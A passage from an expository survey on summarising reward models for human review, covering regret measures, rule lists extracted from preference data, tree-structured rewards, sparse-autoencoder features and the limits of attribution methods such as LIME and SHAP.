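That difference in final scores is a kind of regret, the reward lost by acting on a substitute for the objective. To calculate it, one finds the best behaviour according to the substitute, scores it by the real objective, and subtracts that score from the best one available. Best demonstration measures the reward obtained instead of the reward lost, so a participant who scores 0.75 has a regret of 25% of the difference in reward between the best and worst paths.

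Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, provided that the comparison covers the relevant moves. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects that this limit grows with the size of the rewards, when it should depend on the range of total reward that a system can achieve. Its alternative measure accounts for how the environment responds to actions. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the new measure had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

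Regret measures the consequences, but only under the conditions of the test. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who ranks three options A, B, C and a system that has learned to rank them A, C, B. The system behaves perfectly until A becomes unavailable, and then it chooses C, the worst option. Adding numbers and a second summary shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose A, B and C are truly worth 10, 5 and 0. Summary 1 gives them 10, 0 and 5, and summary 2 gives them 5, 10 and 0.

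| Measure | Summary 1 | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Mean squared error | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| EPIC distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regret when A is available | 0 | 5 |
| Regret when A is unavailable | 5 | 0 |

The summaries tie on three measures, and which of them is safer to act on depends on whether A will be available.

Regret is hard to measure for a language model, because it requires training a model on the substitute and evaluating the result. Accuracy on preference pairs is much easier to measure but a poor replacement. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. Ordinary accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although a wrong score for a response that the language model almost never writes has little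 effect on training. A low score for a mediocre response can even help, by keeping the model from settling on it. The researchers adjusted accuracy to ignore some of the mistakes that were probably harmless. This usually improved its correlation with the true reward gained in training, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly found that the judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test is not always the best one to train with. In an experiment in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses very similar scores improved a language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models. So a summary could predict every choice a reward model makes and still omit the size of the gaps between scores, which a reviewer would need to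 judge how strongly training will push towards each behaviour.

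## What is lost when an objective is written as rules?

Most reviewers already know how to read rules, since company policies and marking schemes are written as rules. Most research on recovering rules starts from preference data rather than a reward model, so the results show how well a list of rules predicts people's labels. They are only indirect evidence about a reward model trained on those labels.

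### From preference pairs to principles

Constitutional AI is a training method that Anthropic published in 2022. People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting from the judgments and searching for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce them.

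For each training pair, a language model proposes principles that might explain the labeller's choice of response, such as "select the more polite output". Many proposals mean nearly the same thing, so a program clusters them by meaning and keeps one from each cluster. A language model then applies every remaining principle to every training pair, voting for one of the responses or marking the principle as irrelevant. The program drops principles that don't help to predict the labels, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few. To test the finished list, a language model uses it to choose between responses in pairs outside the training set.

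By default, the program also drops any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. This guards against principles that fit a handful of pairs by luck, but it would probably also remove a principle about goblins.

Ordinary human preferences make a poor test of such a list, because language models' choices already match many of them. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs of responses, each labeled by four people, GPT-4o did about as well without a list as with one. Findeis and colleagues therefore also flipped every label, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels without a list and 66% with a list drawn from 65 pairs. In a larger run, which used 324 pairs to write the list and 324 to test it, agreement was 34% without the list and 61% with it.

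The lists clearly carried information, but less than a single sentence could have, since reversing every choice the unaided model made would have scored about 66% in the larger run.

Lists of principles can also reveal unintended rewards. In a separate search for biases, a principle favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of AlpacaEval pairs but matched the labels on 73% of those. A principle favouring overly long responses applied to nearly all pairs in two other datasets and matched the labels on about 57% of those. Findeis and colleagues caution that such a match doesn't show that labellers used the principle, and that a list with no harmful principles doesn't show that the data is free of them.

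### Who settles the conflicts?

Given the same lists for the flipped labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance. This was an early sign that the result depends on the executor, and Clifford and colleagues later studied directly how much it does.

The datasets were AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena (votes by people comparing chatbots) and PRISM (conversations, many of them about values and controversial topics). For each dataset, six language models produced lists of 30 principles, first by the original method and then with a refinement step. This step tests candidate principles on a small sample and discards the weak ones. A model then rewrites the middling ones after seeing pairs on which they succeeded and pairs on which they failed. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions, such as one that favours actionable steps unless the user asked for general concepts or product recommendations.

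The table gives averages on held-out pairs.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the list | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
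| Many small trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

In a priority vote, the most accurate principle that applies to a pair decides it alone. The trees learned from the training pairs how to combine the principles' votes.

With the original lists, the language model beat the majority vote by 3.8 points using the same 30 principles. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the model can pick out the relevant principles, interpret vague wording, and use its own preferences where the list doesn't cover a case. If so, some of the accuracy comes from the model rather than the list. Refining the lists brought the gap within the margin of error, but the disagreement over individual pairs described earlier remained.

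Suppose a list has three principles, which favour accuracy, brevity and concrete steps. Response A is accurate, while response B contains an error but is shorter and has clearer steps. A majority vote of the principles picks B, and a priority vote with accuracy first picks A. A language model applying the list might pick either, depending on how much weight it gives the error. A reviewer would want to know whether the objective lets good presentation outweigh a mistake, but can't find out from the list. The reviewer also has to apply the list, and will probably settle the conflict in whatever way seems sensible.

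The choice of executor matters even when principles don't conflict. When two different models both judged an original principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured only 72.2% of the time. A single model agreed with itself across repeated runs 80.5% of the time, so inconsistency within models explains only part of the disagreement. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73.0%. Agreement on whether a principle applied fell from 82.8% to 80.9%, largely because the weakest model struggled with the longer wording.

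### How many principles are enough?

Under majority vote, using more than 20 to 30 principles improved accuracy only slightly. On Chatbot Arena, it reduced accuracy because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

The original prompt limits each principle to 20 words, so a list of 30 has at most 600 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read at an average speed. Keeping all 30 in mind at once is harder, because working memory holds about four chunks. Thirty principles also form 435 pairs, any of which might conflict.

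The plateau may only mean that this procedure had run out of good candidates, so it doesn't show that 30 principles capture everything a list could. Many of the original principles were very narrow. In one list for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the training pairs, or about two of the 520. Such principles fit the data they came from better than new data, and majority vote with the original lists scored 69.5% on the training pairs but 60.7% on held-out ones.

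Lists with little in common can also score almost the same. On PRISM, a list produced by DeepSeek v3.1 favoured responses that express understanding of the user's concern or fully embody a character's traits. A list produced by GPT-4o mini favoured responses that invite the user to say more or give practical advice about cash flow. Each model chose responses using its own list, and they scored 65.7% and 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues picked these two lists because their scores matched, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. The principles may be different signs of the same underlying qualities, or both scores may come mostly from the models' own preferences. Either way, two reviewers who each read one list would form different ideas of what the data rewards, and neither would find a reason in the scores to doubt their own.

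### What it costs to write the settlement down

The obvious remedy is to add the missing instructions to the list. Their length depends on how the executor settles conflicts and on the form in which that method is written.

A decision tree spells out every step as a question, such as which response principle 7 favours. Each answer leads to another question or to a verdict, called a leaf. Under a fixed order of priority, the executor goes down the list and follows the first principle that applies. Each principle needs two leaves, one for each response, and the tree needs one more for pairs to which no principle applies. For 31 principles, that makes 2 × 31 + 1 = 63 leaves.

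An exact majority vote needs a far larger tree. Suppose that all 31 principles apply, so there can be no tie. The tree can't output A until it has found 16 votes for A, because until then B could still win. At most 15 votes are then unknown, so each leaf for A covers at most 2^15 of the 2^31 possible voting patterns. A wins in half of those patterns, or 2^30, so the tree needs at least 2^30 / 2^15 = 2^15, or 32,768, leaves for A's victories alone. For any odd number of principles d, Clifford and colleagues proved a minimum of 2^((d−1)/2) leaves.

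This figure exaggerates the burden on a reader, because "count the votes" describes the same rule completely. But the consequences of a majority vote are harder to foresee than those of a fixed order of priority. If accuracy comes first in a fixed order, a reviewer knows that an inaccurate response can't beat an accurate one on style. Under a majority vote, whether it can depends on how many of the other 30 principles reward style. A language model may settle conflicts in a way that has no short description.

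A priority order is the easiest of these to follow. On the refined lists, its accuracy was 12.5 points above chance, compared with 15.5 for the language model, although the two chose differently on about a quarter of pairs. The researchers limited the size of the single decision trees, which left room for a few dominant principles but not for many weak ones that add up. These trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of pairs.

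### Objectives learned as trees

A developer can also make the objective itself a tree, instead of using a tree to describe it afterwards. The tree then describes the objective completely, but it may not be able to express what people want.

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2021) learned such trees from comparisons between behaviours in four small simulated tasks. Each question in the tree compares one measurement, such as the distance to a goal, with a threshold, and each leaf holds a reward. The algorithm grows a large tree and then prunes it, with a penalty for every leaf it keeps. In a maze containing food and lava, the pruned tree had nine leaves. Learning each tree took about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of human time.

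When 62 people supplied the comparisons, the learned rewards worked well for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum but failed in the maze and in a driving task. Bewley and Lecue could diagnose the driving failure by reading the tree. It correctly rewarded being near the goal, but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and, within the corridor, rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and most of the successful drives people had seen went straight ahead, so the algorithm wrongly included the corridor in the aim.

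Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, found a fault that good performance had hidden. In their task, a cart has to balance a pole while staying within a stretch of track. A system trained on a learned reward tree with four leaves scored a perfect 200, but the tree tested almost entirely for the pole's angle and had no clear boundary for the cart's position. When the cart started at the edge of the permitted track, the average score fell to 7.7, compared with 172 for a system trained on the true reward. A neural network trained on the same comparisons had the same fault, but the researchers could discover it only by training a system and moving the cart.

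The advantage faded as the trees grew. Kalra and Brown had trouble interpreting a tree with just 16 leaves, which scored images of handwritten digits. Systems reached 97.3% of the best possible result when the reward blended all the leaves, compared with 92.9% when it came from a single leaf. But a reader can't trace a blend of 16 leaves back through a few questions, as they can with a single leaf. In two Atari games, neither version matched an ordinary neural network once the researchers excluded the extreme runs.

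A follow-up by Bewley and others, *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (2023), presents trees as a compromise between weighted sums, which can express too little, and neural networks, which people can't read. For language models, the tree now takes a network's ratings as its input. Li (2025) used a network with 27 billion parameters to rate each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A tree with three levels of questions, and so at most eight leaves, then compares the ratings of two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. The tree scored 95.4 on RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench 2, while the reward model it was built from scored 94.3.

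Using the tree did not reduce accuracy on that benchmark, but it made only the last step readable. The tree's first split depends on which response is more helpful, and the network computes that. A reviewer could memorise all eight leaves without learning how the network measures helpfulness.

### Rubrics extracted from preference data

Since 2025, several groups have extracted rubrics from preference data to use as a training signal as well as an explanation. (Others extract features with a separate network, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* does, or explain single judgments in prose.)

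*OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) generate a separate rubric for each prompt and keep it only if it leads to the same choice as the human label. Each rubric is easy to read, but a reviewer has to read a new one for every prompt. The filter also removes cases that no proposed rubric could explain, where the labels may reflect something unexpected.

A shared list is more practical to review. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) proposes five rubrics per pair, checks them against the label, and has a language model group those that pass into a compact set of instructions. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) builds one bank of criteria for all prompts because it assumes that a few criteria, such as factuality and completeness, recur. It concentrates on pairs that are nearly tied.

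Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for short lists in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They extracted about 60 criteria from 70 preference pairs and organised them into five groups. With this list, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 84.6% on four benchmarks. A reward model built on the same language model and trained on 26 million pairs averaged 82.0%. The researchers conclude that the information in human preferences is highly compressible.

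The paper's own results, however, suggest that most of Qwen3-8B's ability to judge responses was already in its parameters, where a reviewer can't read it. With no list, it averaged 81.8%, almost level with that reward model, and the list added less than 3 points. A list from inverse constitutional AI brought it to 84.5%, which is another case of different lists scoring almost the same. Another trained reward model in the same comparison averaged 90.9%, higher than any judge with a list.

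Seventy pairs are also very few for finding unusual rewards. Xie and colleagues stopped when new criteria mostly repeated the meaning of old ones, which is a sensible way to cover common qualities. But if the labels favour an odd habit in one pair in a thousand, 70 random pairs have only about a 7% chance of including an example.

A fixed rubric may also miss errors or become obsolete as the model changes, so *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training. This raised results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. A reviewer who approved the original rubric would have to review it again after training.

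### How much of the rest is noise?

A short list of rules that predicts 65% of labels gets 35% wrong, but some of those errors may be due to noise in the labels. Labellers make mistakes, disagree with one another, and guess when two responses are equally good, and no description of their preferences could reliably predict a random guess.

Some evidence suggests that labellers' reasons overlap little. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used a language model to extract principles from written comments on responses, with up to three people commenting on each response. They kept a principle only if every other person's comments on the response contained a close match. Of 1.2 million extracted principles, about 100,000 remained after this and some milder filters. The test was deliberately strict, though, and people who mention different strengths of a response don't necessarily disagree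 about it.

Judging the reply requires knowing the highest accuracy that any description could reach on the same labels, which can't be determined from how often two labellers agree. If everyone agrees on 32% of the pairs in a dataset and people split evenly on the rest, two labellers agree 66% of the time, and the best possible description also gets 66% of labels right. If every pair instead divides people 78 to 22, two labellers still agree about 66% of the time, but a description that always predicts the more popular choice is right 78% of the time. A list with 65% accuracy achieves 94% of the possible improvement over chance in the first dataset and only 54% in the second.

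Telling these cases apart requires labels from several people for each pair. AlpacaEval has four labels per pair, so researchers could estimate a ceiling there, but Clifford and colleagues don't report a ceiling for any of their datasets. They also object to dismissing pairs as noise when executors disagree on them, since a principle may be too vague for those pairs or the list may not settle a conflict.

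Some of what looks like noise comes from consistent differences between people. Findeis and colleagues produced separate lists of rules for two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. One group seemed to prefer concise responses, while the other group's lists often included rules favouring more detail. A single list for both groups would get many labels wrong even if every participant were consistent.

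When the rules describe a reward model, noise mostly can't explain their wrong predictions. The model may have learned from noisy labels, but it always gives the same response the same score. The rules could therefore predict up to 100% of its choices, and any wrong prediction comes from the rules or from whoever or whatever applies them.

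## What is lost when an objective is shown as weighted features?

A list of principles often doesn't specify which one takes priority when two conflict, but weights do. If concrete steps add 3 points and a factual error subtracts 5, a reader can work out that concrete steps don't make up for an error. But a weighted sum is accurate only if each feature counts separately, and somebody first has to find the features inside a network, where they aren't labeled.

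### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model represents a piece of text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number in the list rarely means much to a reader, because it helps to represent many different ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a few active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes how researchers trained one on the internal numbers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One layer turns the list into feature values, most of which are zero. Another layer tries to rebuild the original list from them:

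x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here x is the original list, each d is one feature's fixed pattern of numbers, and each f is how strongly that feature is active in this text. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and the total size of the feature values, which pushes most of these values to zero. Some versions instead keep only the largest few values.

Nobody chooses the features in advance, so the network may find some that a reviewer would never have thought to test. But the features have no names, so a person or another model has to work out what each one means.

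### From preference pairs to 32 features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Rajiv Movva et al., released October 2025, published at ICLR 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to describe preference data.

The method first uses an embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting response B's list from response A's gives a list that represents how the two differ. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites this difference using 32 features, about four of which are active in any one pair. A positive value means A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does.

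Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". It does this five times, with different pairs each time, and the program keeps the description that best fits the feature on other pairs.

Finally, a regression estimates how each feature relates to the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

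In this formula, z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The regression fits α, β and γ to the labels. People often prefer longer responses, so without ℓ, the weight β for any feature common in long responses would include some of the effect of length. With ℓ included, β shows whether the feature helps when length stays the same.

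The researchers also convert each weight into a change in how often a response wins. In Chatbot Arena, the strongest preference is against refusals, while headings, lists and bold text raise the win rate by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset of responses written to reflect diverse values, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowers the win rate by 34 points.

A reader can't add these effects together to score a response, because each comes from a separate regression and two overlapping features may both get credit for the same preference. The researchers also caution that the features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

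The features are more specific than typical written principles. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features with the top ten principles from inverse constitutional AI for each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles helped predict the labels. None of the principles mentioned the preference for formatting in Chatbot Arena.

Thirty-two short descriptions take only a few minutes to read. An earlier workshop paper, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of what embeddings could predict. In the later study, increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 did not improve predictions, although it raised the number of distinct features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72. The additional features could still be useful to a reviewer, since a reward that rarely applies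 has little effect on average performance.

### What the 67% measures

The study scores predictions by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the predictor gives A a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where the labeller chose A than in a random pair where the labeller chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary 3-billion-parameter reward model on each dataset and fitted a regression directly to the embeddings.

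| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | 32 features | Share of reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 67% |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The 67% is the average of the five percentages. Dividing the average gains instead (0.172 by 0.266) gives about 65%. By the same method of averaging, the features keep 84% of the embeddings' gain.

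About two thirds of the average shortfall was therefore there before the sparse autoencoder simplified the embeddings. The embeddings cover only the responses, not the prompt, and probably contain little about whether an answer is correct. Partly for that reason, the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. A reviewer would learn little from these features about how heavily an objective penalises factual errors.

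The 67% concerns predictions of human labels. It does not mean that the features explain 67% of the reward model's behaviour, since the features and the reward model could be right about different pairs.

The predictions also used the features' numerical values. A reader gets the descriptions, which contain less.

### A feature and its label

Some labellers in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response. The method never used these notes, so Movva and colleagues could check the features against them. A language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the labeller's reason in 60.4% of 5,000 pairs, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random. The feature and the reason only had to share a topic to match, so a note praising a list would match a feature for avoiding lists.

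Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team also rated 47 features that predicted labels. By median rating, 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer, and all 47 were clear. These ratings are opinions about the descriptions and don't show that a reader could use the descriptions to predict a choice.

A more direct test is to check whether each label describes its feature. For each label, a language model marked which response in each of 300 pairs fitted it better. On average, the marks had a correlation of only 0.33 with the features' actual values, and 19.6 of the 32 labels passed a test of statistical significance. With 300 pairs and 32 labels, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a label can pass and still be a poor description. The correlation somewhat understates the quality of the labels, because the model could only mark one response or neither,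 while a feature can be slightly or strongly active.

### Reward models with features built in

A developer can avoid approximating a reward model with features by building the features into it. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with a design called SARM. It processes the prompt and response with the lower layers of a Llama language model, converts the resulting numbers into sparse features, and computes the score as

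r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

where each z is a feature's value and each w is its weight. Nothing comes after this step, so the sum is the score itself. The best version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary reward model built from a Llama model of the same original size. On that benchmark, at least, the readable last step did not reduce accuracy.

The difficulty is the amount a reviewer has to read. The version built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model has 49,152 possible features, of which 144 are active in each response, so comparing two responses could mean reading 288 terms. Showing only the ten largest for each response would be manageable, but the other 134 might together outweigh them.

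The labels can also mislead. GPT-4o wrote them after seeing passages that activated each feature. It called one positively weighted feature "Ethical considerations", but one of the three passages shown for that feature is an offer to answer further questions. A reviewer who read only the label would conclude that the model rewards ethical content, when it may partly be rewarding a polite closing line. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not guarantee that features will match human concepts.

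They also tested a safety feature by multiplying its weight. Scores for safe responses to safety prompts rose while other scores barely moved, which suggests the feature was fairly specific. They did not test whether features stay the same when someone rewords a response without changing its meaning, a gap that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) points out.

Other designs do not use a plain weighted sum. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures a response along 256 directions taken from a sparse autoencoder and feeds the measurements into a small neural network. A reader can still inspect the inputs, but no input has a fixed weight. *SteerRM* (2026) works with existing reward models. It compares responses written in different formats to identify the features that change with formatting, then suppresses them.

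Contributions that add up exactly to a score may also fail to show what causes it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) divided the scores of two reward models into exact contributions from their internal components, then swapped each component's output between the preferred and rejected responses and measured how the score changed. Components with large contributions did not tend to have large effects. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.03 in one model and −0.26 in the other. Changing one component alters what later components receive, and some of them may compensate. SARM has no layers after its features, so it avoids this problem in its last step.

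### What one number per feature leaves out

Even with perfect labels, a weighted sum can't express an objective in which features matter only in combination. Suppose a reward model scores answers like this, and all four cases are equally common:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 1 | 0 |
| Complicated question | 0 | 1 |

The average score is 0.5 for both short and long answers, and for both simple and complicated questions. Neither feature predicts the score on its own, so both get a weight of zero and the best weighted sum predicts 0.5 in every case. Its mean squared error is 0.25, the same as with no features. But the description "it rewards answers whose length suits the question" predicts every score correctly.

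The developer could fix this by adding a feature for the combination, but only if they knew which combination to add. Thirty-two features form 496 possible pairs, and SARM's 49,152 features form about 1.2 billion.

A single weight also doesn't show thresholds. For example, a reward might depend only on length, rising by 1 point per 100 words to reach 3 at 300 words, then falling at the same rate to 0 at 600 words. If responses are spread evenly over that range, the best straight line through the scores is flat, so length gets a weight of zero even though it determines the entire score.

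The penalty for sustainability in the Community Alignment data is a real example. When Movva and colleagues read the responses, they found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request. For instance, someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one response recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the planet. A reviewer who saw only the weight could mistake it for hostility to environmentalism, though about 75% of the labellers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The weight also doesn't show whether the labellers would have penalised sustainability in an answer about recycling, and a reward model trained on their labels might penalise it there.

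Averages across people also hide differences between them. In the same dataset, labellers choose responses with lists far more often than responses in paragraphs, but an estimated 18% of labellers prefer paragraphs.

Adding combinations of prompt and response to the embeddings raised AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, though the average gain across datasets was less than 0.01. Mixture-of-experts reward models go further by changing the weights from prompt to prompt.

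### LIME and SHAP

Attribution methods explain one score at a time by giving credit to parts of the input, such as individual words. Two of the best known are LIME and SHAP.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results and presents the weights as the explanation. In the length example, LIME's weights would correctly show that extra words help a 150-word response and hurt a 450-word one, but neither explanation would hold for the other response.

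SHAP takes the difference between an input's score and the average score over a set of reference inputs, and divides it among the features. To find each feature's share, it reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages those changes over every possible order.

A short answer to a simple question scores 1, and the average score is 0.5. Revealing the answer's length first leaves the expected score at 0.5, and revealing the question then adds 0.5. In the opposite order, revealing the length adds the 0.5. SHAP averages the two orders, so each feature gets 0.25. For a short answer to a complicated question, each gets −0.25. A reviewer who sees both explanations learns that length mattered both times, but has to work out why its effect reversed.

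### When the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods that measure how a model's output responds to tiny changes in its input. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, it examined the 11 words that each method gave the most credit. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of those words had the same rank in both lists.

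That test is strict because it counts the order of the features, and some methods agreed much more when order was ignored. On images, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions. The researchers suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features, in which case it would be worse for long responses.

They also interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Most usually looked at only the top 5 to 10 features, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree. In a separate survey, 86% of responses about how to resolve a disagreement were either arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing. A reviewer in the same position could choose whichever explanation makes the objective look sensible.

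*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less. The reviewer would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### The same number for opposite behaviour

Reviewers have a mathematical reason to distrust some attributions. In the length example, the average score is 1.5. Responses of 150 and 450 words both score 1.5, so SHAP gives length a credit of 0 in each case. But another 100 words would raise the shorter response's score by a point and lower the longer one's by a point.

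*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. The theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, in which the credits add up to the difference between the score and the reference average, and each feature's credit depends only on its own effect when features act separately. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then for any credit and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. The credit depends partly on how the model scores distant reference inputs, so changing those scores can change the credit without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

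Suppose a reviewer uses the credit assigned to a feature to judge whether more of that feature would raise or lower the score. Whatever rule the reviewer follows, the worst-case chance of recognising a rise and the worst-case chance of recognising a fall add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods it covers might do better on networks trained on real data. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images, none of which contained text. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables but was no better than guessing on images.

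The theorem also doesn't apply when the model is known to be a weighted sum, for which these methods give correct answers. SARM's last step is a weighted sum of features, so the credit it gives each feature is reliable. Tracing those features back to particular words is a separate problem, because half a language model lies between the words and the features.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. In one example, the question is whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. For models whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can run the queries, so the reviewer has to read only the answer.

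## What is lost when an objective is shown through examples?

A reviewer can also learn about an objective from examples, such as responses with their scores or recordings of a system trained on it. Nobody has to name the features first, and an example shows several features acting together, which a table of weights may not. But the reviewer has to infer the rule, and many rules may fit the same examples.

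### Two objectives that fit the same examples

This example is adapted from Brown and Niekum's *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A robot moves up, down, left or right through a grid with two rows of three squares. The exit is at the top left, the square to its right is grey, and the other four are white. The robot loses 1 point for entering a white square and none for entering the exit. For entering the grey square, it loses 2 points under objective A and 5 under objective B.

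The table gives the total reward of the best route of each kind.

| Starting square | Avoiding grey | Through grey, objective A | Through grey, objective B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Bottom middle | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Bottom right | −2 | −3 | −6 |
| Top right | −3 | −2 | −5 |

Suppose the reviewer watches the robot start from each of the three bottom squares. It avoids the grey square every time under both objectives. From the top right, avoiding the grey square requires a detour, which the robot takes under B, but under A it goes straight through. A reviewer who had concluded from the bottom starts that the robot stays off grey squares would be right only if its objective were B.

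The fourth example distinguishes A from B, but not B from an objective that subtracts 50 points for the grey square. These two objectives produce the same routes everywhere in this grid and would differ only where avoiding grey meant losing more than 5 points. Brown and Niekum note that infinitely many reward functions explain any given optimal behaviour.

Scores narrow down the possible objectives more than behaviour does, since a reviewer who saw the total of −2 for the direct route could calculate the penalty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* what several kinds of evidence leave open even with unlimited data. A labeller who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry formula and prefer one behaviour to another 73% of the time, the two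 scores differ by 1 point. A labeller who always picks the higher-scoring behaviour reveals the order but not the size of the gap. The gap can be calculated from a labeller's mistakes only if they follow the formula.

### Differences that never change behaviour

Some of what examples leave undetermined about an objective is harmless. Potential shaping, for instance, adds points for entering a situation and subtracts them for leaving it. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and others (1999) with proving that this never changes which behaviour is best, and EPIC ignores it when comparing reward functions.

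In the grid, suppose the grey square has a potential of 4, every other square has 0, and later rewards count in full. Under objective A, entering the grey square now earns 4 − 2 = 2 points, and leaving it costs 4. The direct route from the top right still totals −2, so the robot still takes it. A reviewer reading the new reward table would see a bonus for entering the grey square and might be alarmed for no reason. Recordings of the robot would look exactly as they did before. (Developers can use the same freedom to simplify a reward function without changing behaviour.)

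For a language reward model, which usually scores a response once, the equivalent is adding the same number to every score for one prompt, as described earlier. A reviewer does need to see a difference if it changes the best action in some situation the system can reach, as raising the grey penalty from 2 to 5 does.

Other differences are harmless in one environment and serious in another. Suppose a risky action succeeds half the time. One objective gives 10 points for success and −10 for failure, while another gives 0 either way. Both average 0, so both lead to the same behaviour. If the action later fails 90% of the time, the first objective's average drops to −8, while the second's stays at 0.

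Skalse and colleagues proved a general result about rewards that depend on an action's outcome. Wherever actions have different effects in a new environment, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly could still assign them almost any average reward. A reviewer therefore can't determine from simulator examples what a driving objective will favour on a real road.

### Choosing examples for a program and for a person

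Machine teaching is the problem of choosing the smallest set of training examples from which a known learner will reach the right answer. Brown and Niekum applied it to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from behaviour. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each time the demonstrator takes action a when it could have taken action b, the learner can conclude that

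w · (μ(a) − μ(b)) ≥ 0

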